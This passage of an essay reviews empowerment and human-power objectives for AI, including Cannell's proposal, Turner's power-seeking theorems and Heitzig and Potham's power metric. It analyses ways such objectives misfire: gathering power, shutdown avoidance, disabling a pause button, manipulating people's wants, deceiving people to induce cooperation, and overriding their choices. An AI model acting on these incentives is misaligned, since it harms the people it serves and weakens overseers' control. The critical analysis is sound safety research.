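Yang and colleagues credit the summed objective to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. That paper's joint empowerment is a different quantity, though. It treats all the agents as if they were one and asks how much their combined action can influence the next state:

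E_joint(s) = max over ω of I(a; s′ | s)

Here a lists the actions of all the agents, s′ is the next state, and ω is a way of choosing the actions.

A staircase light with a switch at each end shows how joint empowerment differs from the sum of individual empowerments. Flipping either switch changes whether the light is on. If each person flips theirs half the time, and neither knows what the other will do, then neither person's action changes the probability that the light ends up on. Each has 0 bits of influence, so the sum is 0. Together, the two actions determine whether the light is on, so joint empowerment is 1 bit. An assistant maximising joint empowerment would have no reason to change this wiring, although neither person can rely on having light.

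Neither quantity depends on how influence is divided. If two people each control one lamp, they have 2 bits between them on both measures. The total is the same if one person controls both lamps and the other controls none.

Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues wanted agents to pay attention to one another, and were not trying to protect bystanders. In one of their tests, three simulated agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding. Compared with a standard method for training agents together, adding joint empowerment to the task reward raised the success rate from 80.5% to 95.9% and cut collisions from 53.3% to 13.3%. The agents shared one reward, so none of them could gain at another's expense. The result is good evidence that joint empowerment helps a team coordinate, but it is little evidence about what happens when a user and a bystander want different things.

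### Robots that leave pedestrians room

A robot crossing a crowd is a case with bystanders and no user. van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to reach its own destination while preserving the empowerment of five pedestrians. The reward was a weighted sum:

0.75 · (pedestrians' empowerment) + 0.25 · (task reward)

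The task reward covered arriving, avoiding collisions and keeping a comfortable distance. Empowerment was the influence of a pedestrian's next movement on a map of what was around them one step later. They compared this robot with one trained by a leading method that has no empowerment term, and with one that the pedestrians couldn't see. The average travel times, in seconds, were:

| Robot | Robot's time | Pedestrians' time |
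|---|---|---|
| Without the empowerment term | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| With the empowerment term | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| Invisible to pedestrians | 11.5 | 9.1 |

The pedestrians didn't react to the invisible robot, so they needed 9.1 seconds when nothing disturbed them. The visible robot with the empowerment term didn't slow them down on average, and it arrived only 0.3 seconds later than the robot that made them step around it. In one example, it waited briefly while three people passed, whereas the other robot overtook two of them and forced the third to change course.

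Protecting bystanders required a much smaller sacrifice here than in the hallway, probably because the crowd was in open space. A short pause or small detour there lets everyone through, whereas a box in a narrow passage stays in the way until somebody moves it. The simulated pedestrians also followed a fixed rule for avoiding collisions, so the robot faced only one kind of behaviour.

Thirty people then steered one of the pedestrians in a simulator and rated each robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The robot with the empowerment term got the highest scores. This is one of the few tests in which real people took the bystander's position, but they did so by controlling a figure on a screen, and being cut off in a simulator is less unpleasant than being cut off in person.

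*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses pedestrians' empowerment to evaluate robot navigation methods, whatever the robots were trained for. Baddam and colleagues argue that the usual measures, such as collisions, arrival times and how much personal space robots leave, don't capture how much control people keep over their own movements. In their simulations, pedestrians' empowerment differed significantly between navigation methods and matched intuitions about polite behaviour.

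Using the measure to evaluate robots is less risky than training them on it, because training could teach a robot to exploit the measure's flaws. But a significant difference only shows that the measure can distinguish between methods. Testing whether pedestrians would rank the robots the same way would require real people, and the pedestrians in this study were simulated. The measure also covers only one step ahead, so a robot parked in a doorway at the far end of a corridor would not lower anyone's score until they walked up to it.

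## Empowering humanity as a goal for very capable AI

Baddam and colleagues' measure covers only one step ahead. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell (2022) instead considers AI systems that are more capable than people and plan over very long periods. He argues that such a system could be safe if its goal were to empower people. His claim is much stronger than the one Du and colleagues made for their copilot. He thinks a person's particular goals hardly matter if the horizon is long enough.

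### The argument in three steps

1. Most long-term goals call for the same means. Whatever someone hopes to achieve in fifty years, it helps to be alive, healthy, well informed and rich. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
2. Empowerment measures how much of these means a person has, so it approximates the long-term part of almost anyone's utility, meaning how much they value each possible future.
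3. An AI could therefore serve people by maximising their empowerment, without learning a detailed model of their values.

Cannell also argues that most technical flaws that would make an AI fail at empowering people would also make an AI fail at seeking power for itself. A power-seeking AI has to predict the future, find itself in the predictions and estimate its own empowerment there. An AI that empowers people has to do the same, but find the people in the predictions and estimate their empowerment.

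The similarity creates a problem, which Cannell acknowledges. An AI meant to empower people would start by gathering power for itself so that it could do more for them later. At first, people could not distinguish it from an AI that wanted power for its own sake by what either said or did. He suggests testing such systems in simulated worlds and inspecting their internal workings. A bad objective showed up in the behavior of the dungeon companion and the lander's copilot, but here it might show up only after the AI had become too powerful to correct.

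Cannell also believes that most of what people want is already a form of empowerment. People typically reproduce decades after birth, too far ahead for a brain to plan for directly, so evolution produced brains that seek options in the meantime. He explains status, curiosity and fun this way, and treats sex as the main exception. If he is right, an AI that maximised empowerment would leave out little that people care about.

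Steven Byrnes, who commented on the post and followed it with *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), disagrees. He thinks people have many separate innate drives, which evolution favoured because they tended to keep options open. Fear of heights, for example, stops people from falling off cliffs. But people want fun for its own sake, whatever advantage it gave their ancestors, so an AI that pursued that advantage directly would aim for something other than what they want. This seems right, because the second premise is about what people value, and explaining why those values evolved can't establish it.

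### What the results on power-seeking support

The best-known formal support for the first premise comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [V*(s; R) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V*(s; R) is the highest total reward an agent can expect from s onwards, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. The formula defines power as average success across many possible goals, without using mutual information.

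Turner and colleagues proved that optimal agents tend to keep their options open. Suppose one road leads to a single village and another leads to nine, and a traveller can't leave a village after entering it. If we shuffle the villages' rewards at random, the best village lies on the second road nine times out of ten. More generally, if the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with only one outcome, so most reward functions give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

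This supports the first premise well as a statement about most possible goals. But people's goals aren't chosen at random, and someone who wants to live in the village on its own has a goal in the other tenth. The results also cover only optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. And they describe what an agent would do for itself, so they don't show what an assistant should do for someone else.

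The second premise needs more than this. In the comments, Cannell expresses it as a limit. As β approaches 1,

the plan that maximises Σ β^t · P(w_t) ≈ the plan that maximises Σ β^t · V(w_t)

where w_t is the state of the world at time t, P measures power, V is what the person values, and β is the discount factor. He says that convergence theorems indicate this for a wide class of values. The results of Turner and colleagues don't establish it, and the villages show how it can fail.

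Suppose a person stands at a crossroads from which ten one-way roads lead to ten villages. Staying there keeps eleven outcomes open, or 3.46 bits, while entering a village reduces their empowerment to zero. An AI that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore keep them at the crossroads every day. If the person values a day in one of the villages at 1 and a day anywhere else at 0, setting off for that village today is worth about 99 to them at β = 0.99 and about 999 at β = 0.999, while staying is worth nothing. The person's loss grows as β approaches 1, the limit in which maximising their empowerment and maximising what they value are supposed to converge.

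If the roads run both ways, every place scores the same at a long horizon, as in the maze, so the AI has no reason to help the person travel. The two plans share only the steps that come before the choice, such as staying alive and keeping the roads open.

Cannell has another argument for the second premise. People's values change over time, so errors in a model of them accumulate. He thinks an AI that handled this correctly would end up as uncertain as possible about what people will want, and that maximising empowerment is equivalent to serving people under that uncertainty. This argument has the same problem as the uniform prior behind ESR's theorem, because what counts as an even spread depends on which outcomes the designer lists. It also assumes that knowing people's present values barely helps predict their later ones, which may be true of their taste in music but isn't true of their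 wish to avoid pain.

### Objections that depend on the horizon

Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that only wanted a person to be powerful would oppose their using that power, since using it might mean spending it. Suppose someone could spend $100 on dinner. If their savings grow by 5% a year, the money will buy more each year they wait. An AI that counts only what the person could do later will always have a reason to postpone the dinner.

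Cannell largely concedes this, which is why the title of his post says "almost". He would have the AI learn people's short-term values directly and use empowerment for the rest, or else match its discount rate to theirs. He also thinks many apparent losses of options are exchanges. A tourist who pays for a trip in a deep-sea submarine has less money afterwards, but has learned something and has a story to tell. Someone who eats an expensive meal alone at home more clearly gives up options for pleasure.

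A shorter horizon makes the AI less inclined to hoard, but it can cause other failures. Cannell blames the copilot's hovering on the short horizon of the lander game. Another commenter pointed out that too short a cutoff makes the AI short-sighted, too long a cutoff makes it hoard, and any fixed cutoff will produce odd behaviour near that point.

Learning short-term values is the better remedy, although it brings back some of the inference that the proposal was meant to avoid. Cannell replies that short-term wants are much easier to model than long-term ones, which is plausible because people act on them every day and an AI could soon correct its mistakes. But the AI would also have to know how much a person would give up in the future for a dinner now. People differ widely on this trade-off, which is itself one of their values.

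A long horizon can also make it harder to help without knowing the person's plans. Byrnes later gave the example of deciding in the morning whether to carry lock picks. They might be useful in a city but are probably extra weight on a remote mountain, so whether carrying them is empowering depends on where the person will be that afternoon. Cannell replied that such estimates are always relative to what the agent currently knows. That is a reasonable answer for someone who is packing their own bag and knows where they are going, but an assistant packing for someone else would have to find out or guess.

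### Objections that depend on the model of the person

Another group of objections concerns what the AI assumes people know and how well they choose. Cannell himself points out that some sequence of characters a person could type right now would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. An AI that counted every sequence they could type would treat that money as already theirs. He concludes that a very capable AI would need a realistic model of what the person could work out, and should count only outcomes they could feasibly bring about.

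This restriction would also address the objection of a commenter who called the definition fatally flawed because the AI could force a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Each action would lead to a different universe, so the person's empowerment would be enormous, but they would have no idea which action led where. The lift with the reversed switch has the same problem on a much smaller scale. The box would get a low score under a model that included the person's ignorance.

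A realistic model also has to include people's mistakes. In another exchange, a commenter objected that people aren't fully rational and that some restrictions are wise, such as fences beside stairs and limits on the sale of dangerous drugs. Cannell replied that these restrictions can increase empowerment, because death, disability and addiction remove far more options than a fence does. A small child may not understand what the fence is for, so Cannell would have the AI rely on its own knowledge of the world instead of the child's.

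The reply works for the child, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a toddler has 3 bits of empowerment with the stairs open and 2 bits with them fenced off, and the fence stays up for two years. The fence removes 1 bit in each of those years, or 2 in total. A serious fall would remove all 3 bits in each of the next sixty years, or 180 in total. The fence is therefore worth having if it prevents a fall whose chance was more than about 1 in 90.

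But the same calculation applies, with different numbers, to an adult who wants to ride a motorbike or climb a mountain. Nothing in the formula gives the adult the right to take the risk. If an AI knew far more than any person, it could regard everyone's plans the way a parent regards a toddler's. Cannell also mentions people who restrict their own future access to an addictive drug. That is much easier to accept because they chose the restriction, but the formula would give the same score to an identical restriction imposed by the AI.

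People can also use their power to harm others. The commenter thought it would be terrible if an AI taught people a simple way to build a nuclear weapon in a garage. Cannell accepts that people who gain power may make mistakes with it, but he doubts that this would be so bad if the AI empowered people broadly and helped them foresee the consequences. He thinks this wouldn't be very different from humanity advancing without AI. But it could be different, as in the weapon example, because people might get dangerous abilities long before they had worked out how to live with them. An AI that counted the resulting deaths as lost empowerment would refuse to teach the method. To count them, though, it would have to predict what people would do with the weapon, which requires some idea of their goals.

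### Choices that rightly close options

The remaining objections don't go away with a better horizon or a better model of the person. One is that people sometimes have good reasons to give up options, and Myers and colleagues mentioned having children as an example. Cannell accepts that an AI devoted to a few particular people might try to end reproduction, although he says this becomes less likely the more widely it defines the people it serves. He also finds it plausible that an AI maximising human empowerment would want people to move their minds into computers and reduce the biological population.

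He regards this as a continuation of a trend in rich and educated societies, and claims that nearly all the values that conflict with empowerment concern sex. Byrnes thinks this overlooks raising children. The omission is serious because raising a child is among the longest-term projects most people undertake. A learned model of short-term wants wouldn't cover it, so it falls in the part of a person's utility that empowerment is supposed to approximate.

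JenniferRM, another commenter, raised the case of someone who decides to end their life after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn. Cannell answered that an AI working only for that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, though by then they might be so powerful that what it wanted wouldn't matter. A reply in the thread called this an admission of failure, since people shouldn't have to overpower or negotiate with an AI to get something they might validly want.

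Cannell later argued that preventing suicide counts in favour of his proposal, because an AI fully aligned with human values would also prevent it. He imagines a happy man, Bob, whose brain is struck by a cosmic ray that causes a benign tumour and makes him suicidal. Before the accident, Bob would want the AI to step in if this happened, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure if he believed it would work.

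This is a strong argument for intervening when illness or treatable suffering causes the wish to die. But JenniferRM's example includes neither, and another commenter noted that several countries allow euthanasia. The argument also relies on what Bob wanted before the accident and would want once cured. Those are facts about his values, but an AI that maximised his empowerment would keep him alive whatever his values were.

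People may also want less power for ordinary reasons. The commenter who described the encrypting box suggested that someone might know that power corrupts them, want others to have power, or not want to be able to destroy the sun with a typo. Any measure that always scores more power higher will count fulfilling these wishes as a loss.

One suggestion in the discussion was that the AI should offer help and act only with permission. This would deal with many of the cases above, including the motorbike. But the permission rule doesn't follow from the empowerment measure, so the designer has to add it. An AI that still maximised empowerment would then have a reason to talk people into agreeing.

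### Making people want more power

Byrnes asked in the comments how the formula would distinguish between two plans. In the first, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to the person on Tuesday. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, and from Tuesday on the person gathers more resources themselves. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself.

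However, the AI could do both. Suppose a person has eight options today, and tomorrow will have eight if they save but only two if they spend. Their empowerment is 3 bits today and either 3 bits or 1 bit tomorrow, so persuading them to save raises the two-day total from 4 bits to 6. If the AI also doubles their options on both days, the total is 6 bits without persuasion and 8 with it. Persuasion still adds 2 bits, however much the AI does on its own.

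An AI that measures a person's capacity still has an incentive to change what the person wants, because their habits today determine which state they will be in tomorrow. To remove this incentive, the designer would have to stop the AI from counting gains it made by changing the person's wants, and then specify which kinds of influence are acceptable, allowing advice but ruling out brainwashing.

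Cannell argues that the AI would have no incentive to change a person's long-term goals, although it might want them to look further ahead. It would also have to keep them the same person, because otherwise it would be empowering someone else. But he writes that it seems fairly easy for an AI to use clever words to influence people towards greater empowerment, and that the AI would eventually seek to change some aspects of their minds.

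Steiner answered that an AI would treat identity as a constraint and change everything the constraint allowed. He compared a person's changing values to water running downhill. A small stream may end in the neighbourhood pond, but too many rivers lead to the ocean, where the water keeps no trace of its source. Similarly, anyone the AI persuaded to want power for its own sake would end up with the same goal, whether they began as an ordinary person or a sadist. The two-day example supports him, since the AI gains the same 2 bits whatever the person would have used their options for.

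### Pushing the measure to its maximum

The commenter who raised the problem of the cutoff concluded that human empowerment isn't safe to maximise, even when carefully defined. The worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it hard. Cannell replies that empowerment is unusually robust because the best plans for most goals converge on it. But this reply repeats his second premise, and the crossroads example shows that those plans can diverge.

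The reply also concerns exact empowerment, whereas a real AI would use an approximation. Cannell points out that a bad approximation would hamper a selfish AI just as much. But the selfish AI would then get less of what it wanted, which might be a good thing, whereas an AI trying to help people could seriously harm them if it misjudged their power.

Byrnes doubted in the comments that an AI would learn a robust concept of empowerment from examples. He had no idea how to spend $1 trillion to empower a pet turtle as much as possible, because his own concept comes from everyday cases. An AI maximizing empowerment would have to consider arrangements at least as strange. He suggested that people work out the formula themselves and train the AI on many examples of it. Cannell answered that he had always meant empowerment to be the AI's built-in objective, not something it learns.

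An AI with a built-in empowerment objective still has to identify the people it applies to. When JenniferRM worried that the AI might leave people half-preserved and mutilated, with happy imitations in their place, Cannell replied that this would be a failure to recognise a person's future self, not a failure of empowerment. He admits that recognising the right agents "seems like much of the challenge". Limiting how hard the AI maximises and modelling people as boundedly rational might reduce the damage from such errors, but wouldn't determine whom the AI should serve.

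Cannell prefers an AI that empowers humanity broadly, because maximising one person's empowerment could go badly wrong. He is unsure how to combine many people's empowerment into one number, but suggests it might be enough to treat them all as a single coordinated agent. That would measure joint empowerment, which was a full bit in the staircase light example even though neither person could rely on having light.

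## Measuring the power of many people at once

Neither joint empowerment nor the sum of everyone's empowerment in bits depends on who holds the power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective for AI systems that gives extra weight to people with little power. It measures each person's power by how well they can achieve possible goals, not by information. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 follow-up derives most of the formulas from explicit requirements, much as economists derive measures of welfare.

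### Power as success at possible goals

A person's empowerment can be high even if they never get what they want, for example when their controls are shuffled. Empowerment also doesn't account for their mistakes or for what they expect other people to do. Heitzig and Potham instead start from the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which measures how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

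In their model, a goal is a set of states that a person might want, such as every state in which they are in the kitchen. The person's capability for goal g in state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if s fulfils the goal

C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state that doesn't fulfil it

C(s, g) = γ_h · (average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′) otherwise

The average assumes that the person pursues g, that other people pursue their own goals, and that the assistant follows its real policy. Because the real policy is used, an assistant that keeps overriding someone lowers that person's capability. The factor γ_h, slightly below 1, makes slow success count for less. At γ_h = 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps scores 0.81. Heitzig and Potham say that their requirements would allow other formulas here, and that they chose the simplest.

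The person's power combines their capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log2 Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ

Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log2 k bits of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. At the recommended value of 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different prizes at stake, is worth log2(4 · ¼) = 0 bits.

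An example from the 2025 paper shows how this differs from empowerment. An assistant can do task A or task B for someone who wants one of them. If it promises that button 1 means A and button 2 means B, a person who makes no mistakes can get either, so they have 1 bit of power. If it follows the same rule but keeps the rule secret, the person has to guess, and their power is log2(2 · ¼) = −1 bit. Their empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because each button always produces a different result.

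The exponent also makes the assistant favour goals that are already easy. Suppose someone might want to go to the library or the clinic. Under one bus timetable, they can get to each place half the time, and the squared capabilities add up to 0.50. Under another, they can get to the library 90% of the time and the clinic 10% of the time, and the total is 0.82. The assistant would prefer the second timetable, which is worse for anyone who needs the clinic.

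### Combining people

The power of everyone together is

P(s) = −log2 Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h(s))

where h runs over the people and ξ sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. Each person adds a term that shrinks as their power grows. At ξ = 1, someone with 1 bit adds 1/2 and someone with 5 bits adds only 1/32, so the assistant gains most by helping the person with less. Heitzig and Potham show that this form follows from a list of requirements. One is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise P, and another is that adding someone with unlimited power must leave P unchanged.

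Suppose an assistant can arrange an office calendar in two ways. Each possible goal is to get a particular meeting slot, and each person can be sure of getting any slot open to them.

| Arrangement | Manager | Colleague | Total power | P at ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the manager | 32 slots, 5 bits | 2 slots, 1 bit | 6 bits | −log2(1/32 + 1/2) ≈ 0.91 |
| Share equally | 4 slots, 2 bits | 4 slots, 2 bits | 4 bits | −log2(1/4 + 1/4) = 1 |

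An assistant that maximised the sum would favour the manager, while one that maximised P would share equally. Giving the manager more slots would not change the second result, because the colleague's term alone is 1/2. But if the first arrangement left the colleague with three slots, P would be 1.46 and the second assistant would favour the manager. It would also favour the manager with the original numbers if ξ were 0.5.

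The 2025 paper sets ξ = 1 so that no gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options, but gains to two others can. If three people have 1 bit each, their terms add up to 1.5. Taking one person down to 0 bits and raising the others to 3 bits each lowers the sum to 1.25, so the assistant, which minimizes the sum, would do it. The follow-up gives the general rule that gains to k others can't outweigh the loss if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. For this to protect each person against gains to everyone else in a world of 8 billion people, ξ would have to be about 33. The sum would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

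The formula also treats a person left out of the sum like one with unlimited power, since neither adds anything to it. The designer must therefore keep counting people after they die, or their deaths would raise P. Every birth lowers P unless it gives other people more power, so an assistant might discourage people from having children, as Cannell's might. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population ethics and who counts as human are likely to arise.

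### Combining moments

The last layer covers the future:

L(s_t) = −log2 E[ ( Σ γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−η · P(s_u)) )^ρ ]

The sum runs over the steps u from now on, and E averages over possible outcomes. γ_r makes later steps count for less, η penalises uneven power over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. Suppose one person could have either 2 bits of power on each of two days, or 1 bit on the first day and 3 on the second. With ξ and η at 1 and no discounting, the terms add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.625 in the second. The assistant prefers the lower total, so it prefers steady power.

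Taken literally, this formula gives a higher L if the world reaches a final state sooner, because each step adds a positive term to the sum and a larger sum means a lower L. This is dangerous because an assistant that treated a catastrophe as a final state would count it as an improvement over many years of moderate power. Heitzig and Potham avoid this in their examples of permanent loss by repeating the bad state forever. A model of the real world would have to do the same for every kind of disaster.

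### Soft maximisation

The assistant doesn't always take the action with the highest value. It picks each action a with a probability proportional to

2^(β_r · Q(a))

where Q(a) is the long-term power that would follow. This is soft maximisation, and β_r sets how strongly the assistant prefers better actions. At β_r = 5, the value in the 2025 simulation, an action worth one bit more is 32 times as likely.

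Heitzig and Potham choose this because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power and the assistant's model of the world will contain errors. An assistant that maximised fully could sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out. The 2025 paper adds that some randomness helps the assistant explore.

Softness protects mainly against small errors, however. If a flaw in the model makes a harmful action look 10 bits better than each alternative, an assistant with β_r = 5 is 2^50 times as likely to choose it as any one of them. A soft policy also makes mistakes of its own. If the best action is one bit better than each of 1,000 others, the same assistant picks it only about 3% of the time. Heitzig and Potham note that such an assistant could occasionally flip a switch that destroys the world. They suggest that it plan as if it made more mistakes than it does, which would keep it away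 from such switches.

Soft maximisation also weakens one of their requirements, that people whose power stays the same shouldn't affect which of two options ranks higher. They still don't affect the ranking, but they can affect how reliably the assistant picks the better option. For example, if a single decision could raise one person from 1 bit to 2, an assistant with β_r = 5 helps 97% of the time. If someone else is stuck at 0 bits whatever the assistant does, that falls to 71%, because the stuck person's term makes the two options' scores proportionally closer.

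### What the assistant must know

The assistant needs a world model of the possible states, everyone's available actions and the probabilities of what happens next. It also needs a list of each person's possible goals and a model of how that person would behave given each goal. In the 2025 paper, the behaviour model combines habits with noisily rational planning, and represents social norms through what people expect of one another.

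The assistant never estimates which goal a person has, so in a narrow sense it does help without inferring goals. Heitzig and Potham prefer this because people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't uniquely identify those goals. But the assistant's model gives the probability of an action given a goal, which is what goal inference uses in Bayes' rule, so the assistant could infer goals with it. It is also prone to some of the same errors as goal inference. If it overestimates how well people plan, it will count goals they can't reach as within their power.

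The list of goals matters too, because every entry counts equally. If it contains both "be at the café" and "have a coffee", and one trip achieves both, a person who can only go to the café has 1 bit of power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals with many variants get too much weight. They hope to draw the list from what language models have learned about people in general, which would avoid collecting data on each individual. They also describe an assistant that updates the goals' weights as it watches the person. By changing how fast it learns, a designer could move gradually from their approach to an assistance game.

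### Proofs, calculations and expectations

Heitzig and Potham prove that if an assistant can make binding promises to one perfectly rational person, it does best to promise the plan it would have followed anyway. The person can then act on that knowledge, as with the labelled buttons. The proof assumes that the assistant maximises fully and can communicate its entire plan, which they accept is generally impossible.

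They also derive how many options the assistant should offer. If a noisily rational person with reliability β_h chooses from a menu where each option fulfils a different goal, their power is highest with about (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. At β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options and gives the person 2.40 bits of power. With 100 options, the person would make so many mistakes that their power would fall to 1.51 bits. An assistant maximising empowerment would instead offer as many options as it could. The best number depends heavily on the model of the person, and raising β_h from 3 to 4 increases it from 19 to about 54.

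In one numerical example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, γ_h is 0.99, and the assistant has promised to obey after a fixed number of confirmations. The person's capability for each goal is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two, so the assistant asks once. The 2025 paper had the assistant ask twice because its formula didn't discount the first round of questions.

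Heitzig and Potham say that the assistant will eventually obey, since otherwise the person couldn't attain their goal at all. But the assistant scores each action only by what follows. When an order is irreversible, an assistant that cares about later power and has made no promise seems to always have a reason to ask again.

In another calculation, the assistant has a pause button and a destroy button that a person can use unless the assistant disables them. For most of the values considered, it disables the destroy button but leaves the pause button working. With a baseline power of 100 when the assistant is active and 90 when it isn't, the assistant allows pausing if the person would pause it in fewer than about 1 in 11 steps.

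This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the follow-up describes these baselines as bits but its calculation treats them as numbers of goals. If the assistant's help were worth 10 bits and the choice to pause added 1 bit, the same calculation with ξ · η = 1 would put the limit at about 1 in 1,000, since a more useful AI system has more reason to disable its own pause button.

In one of several less welcome cases in the supplement to the 2025 paper, the assistant could give someone a pill that puts them in a permanent coma. With 100 effective goals at stake, it would provide the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step were below about one in a million. This protects people from accidents, but it also lets the assistant refuse someone who has thought carefully about what they want.

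In a second case, two people can each cooperate or defect, and each would cooperate if they expected the other to defect. With accurate beliefs, one always gets what they want and the other does a third of the time. If the assistant makes each expect the other to defect, both cooperate and each succeeds three-quarters of the time. At ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the lie raises P by about 1.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for false beliefs about other people, though they aren't sure that such effects are undesirable.

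The assistant can also become more powerful than the people it serves. In a third case, it opens boxes of switches, gives people the ones with labels they can read, and keeps the larger number that only it can use. L does not include the assistant's own power, so the objective manages the balance of power between people and AI only where that balance affects what people can do.

The remaining claims are expectations. The follow-up hypothesises, without formal analysis, that the assistant would typically follow social norms and divide resources fairly. The 2025 supplement supports both claims with small examples, but one of them shows that the assistant would give everything to one person if power rose with the square of a person's resources. Heitzig and Potham believe that the assistant would teach people skills and moderate conflicts, but they call this an intuition.

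### One simulation with one person

The 2025 paper tested the objective in a small grid world. A locked door separated a simulated person from their goal, and only the assistant could fetch the key. The assistant first learned how the person would behave for each possible goal, then learned its own policy from the person's power. In all five training runs, the assistant picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

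This shows that the method can produce a useful sequence of actions without a reward for the person's real goal. But Heitzig and Potham counted every open cell as a possible goal, so opening the door raised the person's power mainly by adding cells they could reach. An assistant maximising empowerment or choice might well have done the same, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison. It also included only one person, so it couldn't test how the objective divides power between people. The follow-up doesn't simulate an assistant learning from the objective, and it leaves larger-scale tests to a later paper.

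### How power and information are connected

The two measures are mathematically related. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, connect them through a third quantity called goal revelation, which is how many bits someone watching a sequence of states would learn about the person's goal. Their main theorem puts the quantities in order:

floor set by power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information in the person's real behaviour ≤ empowerment

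The third quantity measures only the influence of each action on what comes after it. It can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all possible ways of behaving. Revelation can't exceed the third quantity, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they ended up getting. If people usually get what they want, the observer is usually right, so the states must reveal a lot about the goal. With N possible goals, the floor is

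B = log2 N − h(e) − e · log2(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I / N

Here I is the person's power, e is the observer's highest possible error rate, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If e is above (N − 1)/N, the floor is zero. If there are four goals and the person can attain each 90% of the time, then at ζ = 1 the states must reveal at least 1.37 of the 2 bits needed to identify the goal. At ζ = 2 the floor is 1.00 bit, or zero if the person can attain each goal only half the time.

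The theorem assumes that everyone can see the whole state and that the person keeps one goal throughout a fixed number of steps. The floor also requires that all goals are equally likely beforehand, that no sequence of states satisfies two goals, and that no goal is fulfilled at the start. The last condition conflicts with the 2026 version of the power measure, in which the present state always fulfils some goal, so the result applies to a modified measure. The floor can also fail if goals overlap. In the café example, power is 1 bit, but the trip gives no information about which of the two goals the person had.

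Under these assumptions, an assistant that raises a person's power also raises the guaranteed minimum of their empowerment. The interface with seven irrelevant switches showed that the reverse doesn't hold, and the one that swapped two outcomes showed that more revelation doesn't guarantee more capability. The proof combines standard results from information theory, so it is fairly easy to check. This is useful because, as the paper discloses, Claude carried out the derivations and drafted the text, although the human authors take full responsibility.

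For overlapping goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another floor, which a company could estimate from records of how people use a system. This floor depends on how often people get what they want, compared with how often they would by chance. Suppose there are ten possible goals, each interaction satisfies two of them on average, and people get what they want 80% of the time. They would get it 20% of the time by chance, so the floor is 1.2 bits. But the records must include what each person wanted, and the success rate is then more useful than the floor, which would still be 0.32 bits if an assistant always withheld what people wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the floor for monitoring, not for training.

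In their random environments, revelation averaged 0.497 bits and the floor averaged 0.274 bits. The state with the highest floor also had the highest revelation in only 41.8% of environments, but on average it ranked above 96% of the other states in revelation.

To avoid drawing up a list of goals, Heitzig and Potham suggest a variant that makes every state a possible goal. But in the example with seven irrelevant switches, the person can reach 64 arrangements within three steps, which would give them 6 bits of power if we ignore delays. With the useful interface, they can reach only five states, the starting point and the four goals, which gives them 2.32 bits. The assistant would therefore choose the useless interface again, because the new measure avoids this choice only when the list of goals leaves out things nobody wants.
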